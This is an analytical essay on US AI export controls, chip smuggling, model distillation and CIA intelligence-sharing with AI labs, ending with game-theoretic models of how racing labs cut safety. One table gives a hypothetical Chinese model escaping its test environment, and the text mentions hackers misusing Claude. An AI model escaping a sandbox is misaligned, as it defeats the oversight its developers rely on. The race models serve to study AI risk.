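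In SemiAnalysis's public evidence, server prices are more informative than the gap between Chinese and Taiwanese trade records. Trade figures for Indonesia and Malaysia imply an average of $350,000 to $450,000 per server, far too much for ordinary machines. China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China, but even a legal shipment through Malaysia would create a difference, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it goes first. SemiAnalysis's full estimate also relies on private sources, and the firm sells the underlying data.

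Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, no longer disputes that smuggling happens. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he added that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that he did not think Nvidia had sold restricted chips to anyone it believed would divert them.

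Enforcement has been uneven. Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying Chinese customers, on 23 November. The Rhodium Group cites reports that the department had stalled the listing for months despite pressure from the Treasury. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) discloses that the Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than Commerce, wrote the November rule. The stalled listing may explain why.

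The new rule seems to be having an effect. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. But they point out that a Chinese company may still build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

### Chipmaking tools

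China would not need to smuggle chips if it could make enough good ones. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuits with very short-wavelength light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. Chinese factories instead use older deep ultraviolet machines and print the finest patterns in several passes. Each pass takes time and adds errors, so the factories make fewer working chips.

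China had bought many deep ultraviolet machines before the Netherlands restricted the better ones in 2023. These machines need regular servicing to keep working. Contract factories abroad are another way around the restrictions. In 2024, analysts who took apart a Huawei AI processor found a chip made by TSMC of Taiwan, which was not allowed to supply Huawei. The November rule makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to use foreign factories in this way.

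The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would go further. It would target the better deep ultraviolet machines and the servicing of those already in China, and give allies 150 days to adopt matching controls, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" in early December, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) in People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet. Congress may not act on the bill until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

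A Dutch company would bear much of the cost of a policy that mainly protects an American lead, and the Dutch government wants to decide for itself. CoCom had the same difficulty with allies. But if Washington can keep the Dutch cooperating, chipmaking tools are easier to control than chips. A lithography machine is about as big as a bus, and Lohn thinks that even someone with stolen designs would struggle to build one and keep it running, because the designs don't include the engineers' decades of experience. He warns that companies are now writing down much of that experience for their AI systems to use, which makes it easier to steal.

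### Models, people and foreign markets

As of December 2026, the United States has no general export control on model weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued one for the most powerful unpublished models as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. The Trump administration never enforced it, and the November rule removed it. Officials can still restrict particular models, as they did with Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

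Protecting weights depends more on the companies' security than on export law, because thieves ignore licensing rules. Lohn argues that restricting a model also gives China a stronger reason to steal it. Anthropic announced Mythos, a powerful hacking model, in the spring but did not release it, so Chinese agencies could not buy access and test it. Anthropic also had a list of thousands of unrepaired software flaws the model had found, which a spy might want even more than the model. Lohn would require large AI companies to meet specific security standards. California's and New York's AI laws call for cyber defences only in general terms.

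Access to models is harder to contain, as the distillation campaigns showed. Chinese hackers have also used Claude to attack real targets, even though Anthropic does not sell it in China and Chinese internet censorship blocks most American models. It is unclear whether distillation breaks existing American laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage. When companies cannot block copying, they can also sabotage it. Lohn mentions leaked Anthropic code that included a routine for spoiling models trained to imitate Anthropic's product. The CIA used a similar tactic in the 1980s, according to Gus Weiss, a White House official at the time. After Vetrov revealed what Soviet spies were looking for, the agency let them obtain faulty designs.

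Customs checks cannot stop skilled people from taking their knowledge abroad. Since 2022, Americans have needed a licence to help make advanced chips in China. Broader limits on researchers, however, could drive away Chinese talent that American laboratories depend on.

Washington also wants to deny China foreign customers. In May 2025, the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules, and two months later President Trump ordered a programme to promote American AI abroad. Huang told the Senate that the United States is "best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". But the November rule makes it harder to sell chips to five large or fast-growing markets. For now, Huawei cannot easily win customers there, because China does not have enough chips for itself.

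Chinese models are much easier to export. By the end of 2025, developers had published over 100,000 models based on Alibaba's Qwen, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. A government can ban a Chinese app, but it has little control over a foreign company that runs a free model on its own servers. As more companies do this, Washington has less that it can threaten to cut off.

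### How short of chips China is

The best evidence for containment is how much less computing power China has. Luong estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4 in 2025, while Alibaba used 1.5 × 10²⁵ for its largest Qwen model, about one thirty-third as much. Even the Chinese analysts cited in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, thought that tighter controls could partly constrain access to advanced computing, though they also expected a faster move to Chinese chips.

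The Rhodium Group has estimated what stricter controls could achieve. It compares computing power in the United States with the computing power available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. In one scenario, Trump makes deals with China and lets Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers. In the other, he and Congress stop chip smuggling, unlicensed renting and H200 sales to China.

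| American compute as a multiple of China's | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealmaking | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict controls | 12 | 17 | 5 |

These are scenarios, and the likely outcome in the study is somewhere in between. But they show how much the effect of chip controls depends on tool controls. If Chinese factories do well, strict controls on chips leave the United States with five times China's computing power in 2030 instead of three times. If the factories do badly, strict controls increase the US lead from five times to 17 times.

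Chinese factories have made some progress in producing AI chips. TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model. Answering customers' questions takes up a large part of a laboratory's computing power, so using Huawei chips for this can free Nvidia chips for training. The report doesn't show that DeepSeek could train a frontier model on Huawei chips alone, which is harder because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks without failing.

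A laboratory can also get more out of the chips it has, sometimes with the seller's help. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Lutnick, citing Nvidia documents, that the company had given DeepSeek extensive technical assistance. He also alleged that the Chinese military later used the resulting models, according to *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (Nellis, 2026). If the advice made DeepSeek's training a third faster, it helped as much as a third more chips would have. The military allegation is less telling than it sounds, because any army can download the models DeepSeek publishes, and the letter as reported does not show that Nvidia knew of any military use.

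China can also retaliate. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the day after officials made the November rule public, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). China processes most of the world's rare earths, which many industries need, and restricted exports of some of them in 2025.

### How long a shortage delays a rival

Epoch AI estimated the computing power of Huawei's Horinger site at 7 per cent of that of the largest American site. A rival with that share of the leader's computing power would need about 14 times as much as it has (1/0.07) to train the leader's best model in the same time.

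It could also wait for better algorithms. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that these reduce the computing needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. The wait is t years, where

6^t = 1/0.07, so t = ln(14.3) / ln(6) ≈ 1.5

After about 18 months, the rival could train a model as good as the leader's present one without a single extra chip.

This assumes the rival gets all the same improvements. If the leader kept enough of them secret that the rival's efficiency rose by a factor of only 2.45 a year (the square root of six), the wait would double to about three years. Secrecy about algorithms could therefore be as valuable as a very large advantage in chips.

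The example also uses one site to represent a whole country. In the Rhodium Group's comparison of national totals, strict controls would double the American advantage in 2027, from six times China's computing power to twelve. By the same formula, that would extend the American lead by less than five months, from 12 months to about 17. Each further doubling would add the same amount.

The leader also keeps improving, so it will have a better model by the time the rival matches today's best one in 18 months. If both improve at the same pace and the ratio of their computing power stays the same, the rival will remain 18 months behind. Containment can therefore delay a rival's access to each new ability but cannot prevent it.

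The formula probably overestimates the delay. CAISI put the best Chinese models six to eight months behind in mid-2026, rather than 12. Distillation may account for some of the difference. American computing power is also divided among several competing companies, which use much of it to serve customers, so no American laboratory trains with close to the national total.

A five-month lead could still be very useful if the leader had a plan for it. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, expect to need about that long to replace the cryptography in which they found weaknesses. The same lead would be much less useful to a government that wanted to stay ahead for a generation.

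### Adoption or invention

A lead in building models may also be the wrong thing to protect. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain power from technologies such as electricity or computers more by spreading them through the whole economy than by inventing them or dominating one new industry. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the stronger economy partly because it trained many more ordinary mechanical engineers and used machine tools in more industries. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and some chips, but American businesses used computers more widely.

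Luong thinks China is following this kind of strategy. Free models attract developers who improve them, which attracts more developers. Factories then use small versions of the models, collect data that nobody else has, and use it to improve the models further. A camera system that checks products on an assembly line doesn't need a frontier model or the best chips, so American export controls barely affect it.

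But one of the paper's main examples, a factory in Guangdong that uses AI for inspections, saves only about $140,000 a year. Luong also acknowledges that Chinese industrial data are scattered and that data centres in some subsidised regions have stood mostly idle. Ding found in an earlier study that China was much worse at spreading new technologies than at inventing them. So even if his theory is right, it may favour the United States.

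Adoption also takes computing power. A country that wanted to give every office worker an AI agent would need a great many chips, so the chip shortage may limit China's strategy more than Luong suggests. And some kinds of power don't depend on adoption. An intelligence agency needs only one model and a few people who know how to use it to break a rival's codes. Ding's cases unfolded over decades, while the companies' models found the cryptographic weaknesses before the models were released.

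### Whether a short lead could be enough

Supporters of strict controls have a stronger reply. If AI systems could soon build their successors without human help, the country that got there first might pull so far ahead that a rival's factories, and its 18-month wait, would no longer matter. The Rhodium Group describes this as the fundamental disagreement over export controls. Anthropic and its allies think the United States has limited time to use its advantage in computing power. Huang and others expect such AI to be another step in normal progress, and think tighter controls would only speed up China's efforts to make its own chips. Each side has a commercial interest in its answer, since controls hold back Anthropic's competitors and cost Nvidia sales.

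Faster research would not automatically lengthen the lead. If AI researchers doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the computing needed for a given capability would fall 36-fold a year instead of sixfold. A rival that received the improvements as quickly as before would then wait nine months instead of 18. The lead would grow only if the leader kept the improvements to itself or used its extra chips to find new ones faster than the old ones spread.

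Export controls can help restrict access to chips, but they do very little to keep algorithms secret. Secrecy depends on what a few private laboratories publish, whom they hire and how well they guard their computers. The laboratories' security staff can see attempts to break in, but they often cannot tell who is behind them or what else the same people are after. Intelligence agencies can sometimes find this out.

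## Whether spy agencies should share what they know with AI companies

American agencies have warned companies about foreign spies for decades. On 8 December 2026 the Washington Post, citing officials, reported that the CIA was also sharing secret economic intelligence with top AI companies. Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026) quotes the story's opening, which describes the briefings on China's AI work as a way to help American firms keep their lead. The Post added that the briefings "appear to break with a long-standing policy" against giving companies the foreign trade secrets that spies collect.

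### What the Post reported

The CIA has set up a new unit to share the intelligence, according to *CIA shares secret intelligence on China's AI efforts with US tech firms* (2026), the Turkish news agency Anadolu's account of the story, carried by The Express Tribune. The companies reportedly include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, but the Post could not independently establish which firms were taking part or how much intelligence they were getting. The CIA declined to comment, and ODNI did not answer the paper's questions. Officials justified the briefings by pointing out that China takes American technological secrets and gives them to its own companies.

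Vesti, a Russian state news service, adds that one of the Post's sources said the CIA had notified Congress. It also states, without the Post's caveat, that the five companies receive the intelligence.

The accounts omit the most important detail, the content of the briefings. "Intelligence and analysis" could mean a general talk about how fast Chinese laboratories are improving, which a company could get from a good consultant, or a stolen description of how one of them trains its models, which would be a trade secret.

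In September, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said publicly that the United States was spying more broadly on China and that Chinese firms in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology were legitimate targets, according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026). He was talking about collection, which the agencies have always allowed themselves when the government needs the information, rather than the separate step of passing the results to the target's competitors.

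Information also flows from the companies to the government. The Intercept (2026) obtained details of four Pentagon contracts with AI companies, each with an "information sharing" provision. The companies agreed to provide their best language models and to help inform the Defense Department's strategy on frontier AI. This adds to the risk of circular reporting, since a laboratory's own guess about China could come back to it in a briefing.

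### The rule on trade secrets

President Obama put the rule in writing in January 2014, in Presidential Policy Directive 28. It allowed agencies to collect foreign companies' private commercial information or trade secrets "only to protect the national security of the United States" or of its partners and allies, and not to give "a competitive advantage to U.S. companies and U.S. business sectors commercially". Under a footnote, catching a foreign firm breaking sanctions or trade rules did not count as competitive advantage.

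President Biden replaced most of the 2014 directive in October 2022, though news reports usually still cite it as the rule in force. The White House's *Partial Revocation of Presidential Policy Directive 28* (2022) kept only two sections and a classified annex, and the passage on trade secrets was in neither section. The White House's *Executive Order on Enhancing Safeguards for United States Signals Intelligence Activities* (2022), issued the same day, restored the passage in nearly the same words. As of late October 2026, President Trump had not lifted the ban, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by the Chinese site Ifeng. He could do so at any time without asking Congress.

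The CIA's lawyers could make a reasonable case that the briefings comply. The order restricts why agencies collect secrets, so the lawyers could argue that the CIA collected these for the president and shared them afterwards. The order also covers signals intelligence, meaning intercepted communications, and not reports from human sources inside a Chinese laboratory. Finally, the lawyers could argue that a lead in AI is a matter of national security, whatever its effect on OpenAI's profits. That last argument would excuse almost anything, since officials now say the same of most advanced industries. All three arguments explain why the Post wrote "appear to break".

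The policy is much older than the directive. In the early 1970s, when Japanese carmakers were threatening Detroit, the Nixon administration considered sharing intelligence with American manufacturers, but the president's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board rejected the idea as "inappropriate". Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA under President Carter, raised it again inside the agency and met strong resistance. In a 1991 article, he asked why a country that steals military secrets should worry about stealing economic ones. *The Case for Economic Espionage* (2026) tells this history fairly. In that October article, David Cohen, who was deputy director of the CIA under Obama and Biden, argues for ending the ban.

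Robert Gates, who led the CIA when the Cold War ended, told Congress in 1992 that the agency would only help American companies protect themselves. He liked to quote an overseas officer who was prepared to "give my life for my country, but not for a company". A commission that reviewed American intelligence in 1996 strongly endorsed the ban on spying for companies' benefit.

Obama then tried to persuade other governments to adopt it. In September 2015 he and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The G20 countries made a similar pledge that autumn. The understanding between Obama and Xi covered hacking but not recruiting an employee to steal secrets, and left both sides free to hack companies for government use. Baker (2025), in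 *Should American Spies Steal Commercial Secrets?*, cites a 2018 judgement by the law professor Jack Goldsmith that Chinese commercial hacking "never came close to ceasing", and notes that neither China nor the G20 has renewed the pledge.

### Warnings and competitive secrets

Nobody seriously objects to an agency telling a laboratory that someone is trying to rob it. Michael Kratsios promised American companies this sort of help in his April 2026 memo on the copying of their models. An agency can also tell a company many other things about a foreign laboratory, and they differ in how much commercial advantage they give:

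| What the agency tells the company | Example | Commercial advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is targeting it | A recruiter who contacted three of its engineers works for a Chinese agency | None beyond keeping what it has |
| A rival had an accident | A Chinese model got out of its test environment by a method that might work elsewhere | Little |
| How far a rival has got | A laboratory in Hangzhou will match the company's best model in about three months | Some, since it affects prices, release dates and spending |
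| How a rival works | The settings that let the laboratory train on 50,000 Huawei chips without constant failures | Potentially large |

The first two rows clearly fit the old policy, and the last is what Obama and Biden meant to forbid. Progress reports are harder to categorize, because a company might use one to decide how urgently to protect its computers or how much safety testing to skip.

One piece of intelligence can belong in more than one row. Suppose the CIA wants to warn a laboratory that a Chinese competitor has stolen its method for generating training problems. To show this, the agency may have to describe how the competitor uses the method, including any improvements it has made. A company could therefore learn a lot about its competitors' work from such warnings, especially if it had a good lawyer to press for details.

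The case for more warnings is strong. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. *Ramping Up Corporate Counterintelligence* (Eichensehr, 2026) urged Congress to find out whether other important companies were as oblivious to espionage as Nvidia seemed to have been, and to push them to improve their defences. Agencies can also help a company by warning it, without having to decide that it deserves to beat its competitors.

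### The case for ending the ban

Cohen's best argument is that AI companies are the ones who can use the information. During most of the Cold War, the technology that mattered to national security came from government programmes, so a report on a Soviet rocket went to people who were building American rockets or paying for them. If the CIA now learns of a better way to train a model, the companies can use it, but no government department can do much with it.

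*The Case for Economic Espionage* also argues that restraint now harms the United States. It cites a count of 224 Chinese-sponsored espionage incidents against the country between 2000 and 2023, more than half of them aimed at commercial technology. Allies spy on American companies too. Pierre Marion, who ran French intelligence in the early 1980s, admitted that President Mitterrand had ordered the service to steal American technology companies' secrets. According to news reports, the service also put microphones in the first-class seats of Air France jets.

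Americans used to have a good argument against sharing, which was that the country with the most secrets gains from a general ban on passing stolen secrets to companies. Cohen replies that China is now contesting or erasing the American lead in many fields. That is only partly true in frontier AI, where Chinese spies still have more to learn at Anthropic than the CIA has at DeepSeek. But the argument worked only if American restraint persuaded other countries to hold back, and China did not hold back.

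According to Ifeng, Cohen would have agencies spy for commercial purposes only on adversaries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and share the results only in specified frontier technologies. He wants the president to lift the ban openly and set rules to keep the intelligence from serving partisan or personal ends. The CIA's briefings apparently began without either step. If they contain trade secrets, the administration has adopted the part of his proposal that helps companies without its restraints on officials.

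Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, argues for closer contact because spies collect better intelligence when a demanding customer keeps telling them what is useless. He recalls hearing about a general who was about to send tanks into Iraq in the first Gulf War. After briefings on Iraqi leaders and troop positions, the general asked how deep the sand was, and nobody knew. An AI engineer could help the CIA in the same way by explaining which of forty facts about a Chinese training run is surprising.

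Suppose a spy agency gives an American laboratory a stolen Chinese technique that cuts the computing needed for training by 30 per cent. A run that would have cost $500 million now costs $350 million. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, about sixfold a year, the saving equals ln(1/0.7)/ln(6), or a fifth of a year's ordinary progress. The laboratory has gained about ten weeks, or less if the Chinese developer would soon have published the technique anyway. That gain is useful but modest, given that the source who supplied the technique may go to prison.

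The best historical evidence comes from East Germany. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), the economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson matched reports from the Stasi's informants in the West to productivity in East German industries. Industries that received more stolen information narrowed their productivity gap with West Germany. So industrial espionage can help a country that is behind, but an American laboratory that is already ahead would probably gain less from it.

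### Who gets the secrets, and who pays

Government lawyers have traditionally responded to Turner's question by asking, "Who do we give it to?" If the technique in the example saves $150 million a run, an agency that gives it to five companies heavily subsidizes each of them and puts every American start-up at a disadvantage. The agency cannot give it to everyone, because the technique would not stay secret. Some small firms have poor security or foreign investors, which are fair reasons to exclude them but also convenient excuses for doing so.

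Peter Chase, a former American diplomat now at the German Marshall Fund, told the South China Morning Post that corruption was the most obvious problem with Cohen's plan. Officials would have something valuable to give away, and companies would lobby for it. Baker suspects that this happened in China, though he admits he may be wrong, and that generals who oversaw the hacking of Western firms began selling the results to the highest bidder. He still supports a careful experiment in commercial intelligence, limited at first to industries that China has targeted for national security reasons. The companies would need cleared staff and buildings, audited computer security and limits on foreign influence.

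Those conditions would be awkward for AI companies. In *Government Spying for Commercial Gain*, an article from the early 1990s that the CIA has published, Burton asked what would happen when an American multinational passed intelligence to its divisions abroad. Google's main AI laboratory is headquartered in London, so intelligence restricted to cleared Americans in California might never reach the people best able to use it.

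Retaliation is harder to judge because China already spies on American laboratories, but it could respond in other ways. After Ellis's remarks, China's commerce ministry spoke of "bandit logic" and threatened to use the Counter-Espionage Law, Xinhua reported. That law gives the authorities broad powers over foreign companies' staff in China. CNA's *China slams 'bandit' CIA after economic espionage remarks* (2026) noted that the exchange came shortly before a planned meeting of the two countries' leaders. In October Chinese ministries also proposed tighter protection for trade secrets and new limits on exporting 14 technologies, including some in AI, though they may have planned these measures anyway.

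The companies could also lose trust elsewhere. A European government choosing an American model for its hospitals would have to consider what help the supplier and the CIA give each other. Chinese officials would have a better excuse for treating American safety researchers as spies. Chase adds that innovators disclose secrets to governments, for instance in patent applications, because they trust officials to keep them. Few would file for patents in a country known for passing such secrets to competitors.

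*Offensive Economic Espionage?* (2013) proposed letting the victim of a theft steal something back once it had traced the attack to a particular state with enough confidence. The spying would at least respond to an actual theft. But companies find this kind of attribution hardest, and a laboratory that got it wrong would have committed a crime against an innocent competitor.

Sharing can expose sources even when nobody leaks. If only six people at a Chinese laboratory know which method made a training run fail, and an American company drops that method a month later, the Chinese security services would have six suspects. Britain faced this problem in the Second World War after breaking German ciphers. Before attacking Axis supply ships in the Mediterranean, the British often sent a reconnaissance plane for the crews to see, so that the plane would seem to explain how the convoy had been found.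 The CIA could similarly look for a public paper containing the same idea and point the company to it, but no such paper exists for the most valuable secrets.

Finally, companies could come to depend on the agency. Burton pointed to the Soviet Union, which spied successfully on Western industry for decades and still could not keep up. Glitz and Meyersson found some support for this worry in East Germany, where stolen information seems to have displaced some of the country's own research. American laboratories spend far too much on research for a few briefings to have that effect. They could more easily come to rely on the CIA for their picture of China, because an executive who hears every quarter that a rival is closing in has no independent way to check.

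Burton concluded that spying for companies was not worth the trouble and that countries should agree to renounce it. The Obama-Xi understanding tried the second idea and failed, but his first conclusion has held up better. American AI companies in 2026 would gain modestly from stolen methods, while favouritism and exposed sources are serious problems, so the ban still looks sensible for methods. Favouritism and theft matter less for reports on a rival's progress, but those reports raise a separate problem.

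### How a close race makes developers less careful

In *Racing to the precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple mathematical model of teams racing to develop a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety takes effort that could have gone into speed, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first.

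A team receives a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if the winner causes a disaster, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know that the leader is ahead by D, and the leader chooses safety s. The follower reasons as follows:

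1. To win, it must make up the difference by choosing a safety level below s − D.
2. If it does so by the smallest possible margin, it wins with a safety level of almost s − D. Its expected payoff is therefore almost s − D.
3. If it lets the leader win, there is no disaster with probability s, and its expected payoff is s(1 − e).
4. Cutting corners pays if s − D > s(1 − e). This simplifies to es > D, or s > D/e.

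The leader can therefore afford a safety level of D/e and no more. If it is any more careful, the follower will overtake it by being reckless. When D is smaller than e, the risk of disaster is

1 − D/e

and when D is at least as large as e, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.4, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and the risk is 20 per cent. If the leader chose 0.9, the follower could expect a payoff of 0.45 by losing but almost 0.5 by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.5, so it would race. With a lead of only 0.1, the leader can choose only 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the risk is 80 per cent.

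Even an accurate briefing could therefore be dangerous. A leading team that learns its lead is 0.1 will drop safety measures it would have kept if it had believed the lead was 0.4. A false alarm does the same harm, because if both teams wrongly believe the lead has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.1, they raise the risk from 20 per cent to 80 per cent.

Complacency can make the leader lose the race while lowering the risk of disaster. Suppose the leader wrongly believes its lead is 0.4 and chooses a safety level of 0.8, when it is really only 0.1 ahead. A follower who knows the truth can win with a safety level just under 0.7. The risk of disaster is then about 30 per cent, far below the 80 per cent that accurate knowledge would have produced. Someone who thinks of frontier AI mainly as an advantage would call this an intelligence failure, but someone more worried about disaster might prefer it.

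### When information lowers the risk

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman summarise their result as a general one: the more teams know about each other's capabilities, and about their own, the greater the danger. Their equations give a more complicated answer. In the model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum, which is larger when skill matters more than corner-cutting. Call the maximum m. With two teams, and safety never above 1:

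- Teams that know no capabilities at all choose a safety level of m/(2e).
- A team that knows only its own capability chooses c/(1 + e).
- When both teams know both capabilities, the winner's safety level is D/e.

Averaging over all the possible capabilities, with e = 0.5, gives these risks of disaster:

| Maximum capability m | Teams know nothing | Each knows only its own capability | Both know both |
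|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

In every row, the average risk is lowest when laboratories know neither their own capability nor their rivals', as the paper's summary says. But laboratories already know how good their own models are, so a briefing moves them towards knowing their rivals' capability as well. That lowers the average risk in the top two rows and raises it in the bottom two. The effect reverses at a maximum capability of about 1.7.

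Learning a rival's capability can lower the risk because some races turn out not to be close. When m is 1, the lead has a one-in-four chance of being at least 0.5, and a leader who knows it is that far ahead can be completely safe. A leader who knows only its own capability must allow for a strong rival that may not exist. Americans did this during the missile gap, until satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union was not ahead.

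Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager studied the same problem in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). In the earlier model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. In theirs, a small advantage may bring anything from slightly better odds to near-certain victory, depending on how decisive the race is. They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

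They also found that disclosure can either raise or lower risk. Teams that learn they are close cut corners, while a team that learns it probably cannot match its rival has less reason to gamble. The second effect can outweigh the first when the race is highly decisive, which they present as a correction to the view that more information always means more risk. The top rows of the table are consistent with this, because the older model assumes the most decisive race possible.

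Neither result settles what the CIA should do, partly because nobody can measure m or e for real laboratories. The models also assume that both teams learn the same things and that each knows the other has learned them, but CIA briefings go only to Americans. Chinese developers can follow American progress from released models but not from unreleased ones, and they may now assume that American companies know more than they do. This could make them more reckless, or more cautious about what they write down.

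The formula depends on the follower's enmity, e, not the leader's. If the lead stays at 0.4 but e rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the level of safety the leader can maintain falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and the risk rises from 20 to 50 per cent. So telling Chinese companies that they are legitimate targets could make the race more dangerous even if the resulting intelligence is perfect. However, enmity is fixed in the models, so they do not include any effect that a briefing or speech might have on it.

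When there are more than two teams, the top two may both be American. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in the same kind of cryptography at about the same time, which suggests that they are closer to each other than either is to DeepSeek. In the model, the leader has to deter every follower, so its safety is limited by the smallest ratio of lead to enmity (D/e) among them. For example, an American rival 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.5, while a Chinese rival 0.4 behind with an enmity of 0.9 allows about 0.44. The Chinese rival therefore sets the limit, even though it is much further behind. If its enmity were slightly lower, the American rival would set the limit instead, and a briefing about China should change nothing.

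Both papers also treat safety only as a disadvantage and assume that teams cannot agree to slow the race. Real companies have other reasons to be careful, including customers, lawsuits and their own staff. Information that makes an unrestricted race riskier may also allow governments to verify a limit and stop racing, although that works better if both sides have the information.

Briefing companies only when the lead is large would work once or twice, until executives noticed that the CIA had stopped briefing them and concluded that the lead had shrunk. A regular briefing with a range and a confidence level would be safer than selective reassurance or a single dramatic number, because a company told "three to twelve months, low confidence" has less reason to abandon a two-week safety test. The few executives with clearances would still have to explain any change of pace to colleagues who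 had not heard the briefing and could not ask what was in it.

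## How the briefings bear on researchers

Few people who train frontier models will attend a CIA briefing, but what officials and executives do after one can affect whom a laboratory hires, whether its staff can safely visit their parents, what they may publish and how long they have to test a model.

The clearest public example is British. In April 2024 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, briefed the vice-chancellors of leading universities on foreign states' attempts to obtain their research. The government then said it was considering security vetting for academics with access to sensitive work. Nobody outside government has traced a secret briefing on a Chinese AI laboratory in the same way, so outsiders have to judge each step separately:

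| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies judge that China is trying to obtain American AI | Documented | Public assessments and warnings |
| Officials tell legislators, universities and companies | Documented | Open hearings, MI5's briefing, the CIA's new unit |
| Universities and funding bodies investigate staff as a result | Documented | American medical research after 2016 |
| AI laboratories screen staff and restrict access because of official warnings | Plausible | They did both after such warnings, but they also fear American competitors |
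| Chinese-born researchers leave the United States because of suspicion | Plausible | A survey of intentions, and migration with several possible causes |
| A secret briefing about a close rival makes a laboratory cut its safety tests | Unsupported | No public case, though some models of AI races predict it |

A company that hears a warning about theft will probably restrict access and run background checks. If it hears that a rival is three months behind, it is more likely to bring forward a deadline. Companies would do some of both without the briefings, because they also have competitors nearby.

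### Evidence that the threat is real

On 21 July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that foreign spies were targeting American AI laboratories and that American agencies were doing too little about it. The open hearing was part of a year-long review of how threats had changed since the attacks of September 2001, according to the committee's *Crawford announces open full committee hearing* (2026). Frank Cilluffo, who worked on homeland security under President George W. Bush, said that officers of China's Ministry of State Security would now be "looking at frontier model companies", DiMolfetta reported. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser to President Trump, said that two decades of counterterrorism had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese spies in American firms.

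None of the witnesses DiMolfetta quotes identified a spy inside a frontier laboratory. They mostly wanted more money and attention for counterintelligence, the work of detecting and stopping foreign spying. The White House had told agencies to help protect American AI, but it had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one it had for quantum research. The agencies are also becoming customers of the companies they are supposed to protect. According to ExecutiveGov, the committee's intelligence bill that month combined counterintelligence reforms with a large increase in funding for frontier AI in spying and cyber operations.

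David Feith's *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, testimony to the same committee, gives a more detailed proposal. Feith, a former Trump administration official now at the conservative think tank the Hudson Institute, wants counterintelligence officers to extend their work to private companies, because these now hold much of the most sensitive technology. In Feith's view, a company crosses a "counterintelligence threshold" when its work becomes strategically important, and the government should then offer it warnings, a named contact and voluntary security assessments.

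Under Feith's proposal, the government would give frontier laboratories classified warnings and help them vet staff, and the laboratories would have to meet standards for monitoring employees and limiting access. They would look for undisclosed affiliations and unusual activity while protecting civil liberties. Feith also points out that laboratory employees "travel, change jobs, publish research", all ordinary parts of a researcher's career, and he calls the resulting openness both a source of innovation and a "massive attack surface".

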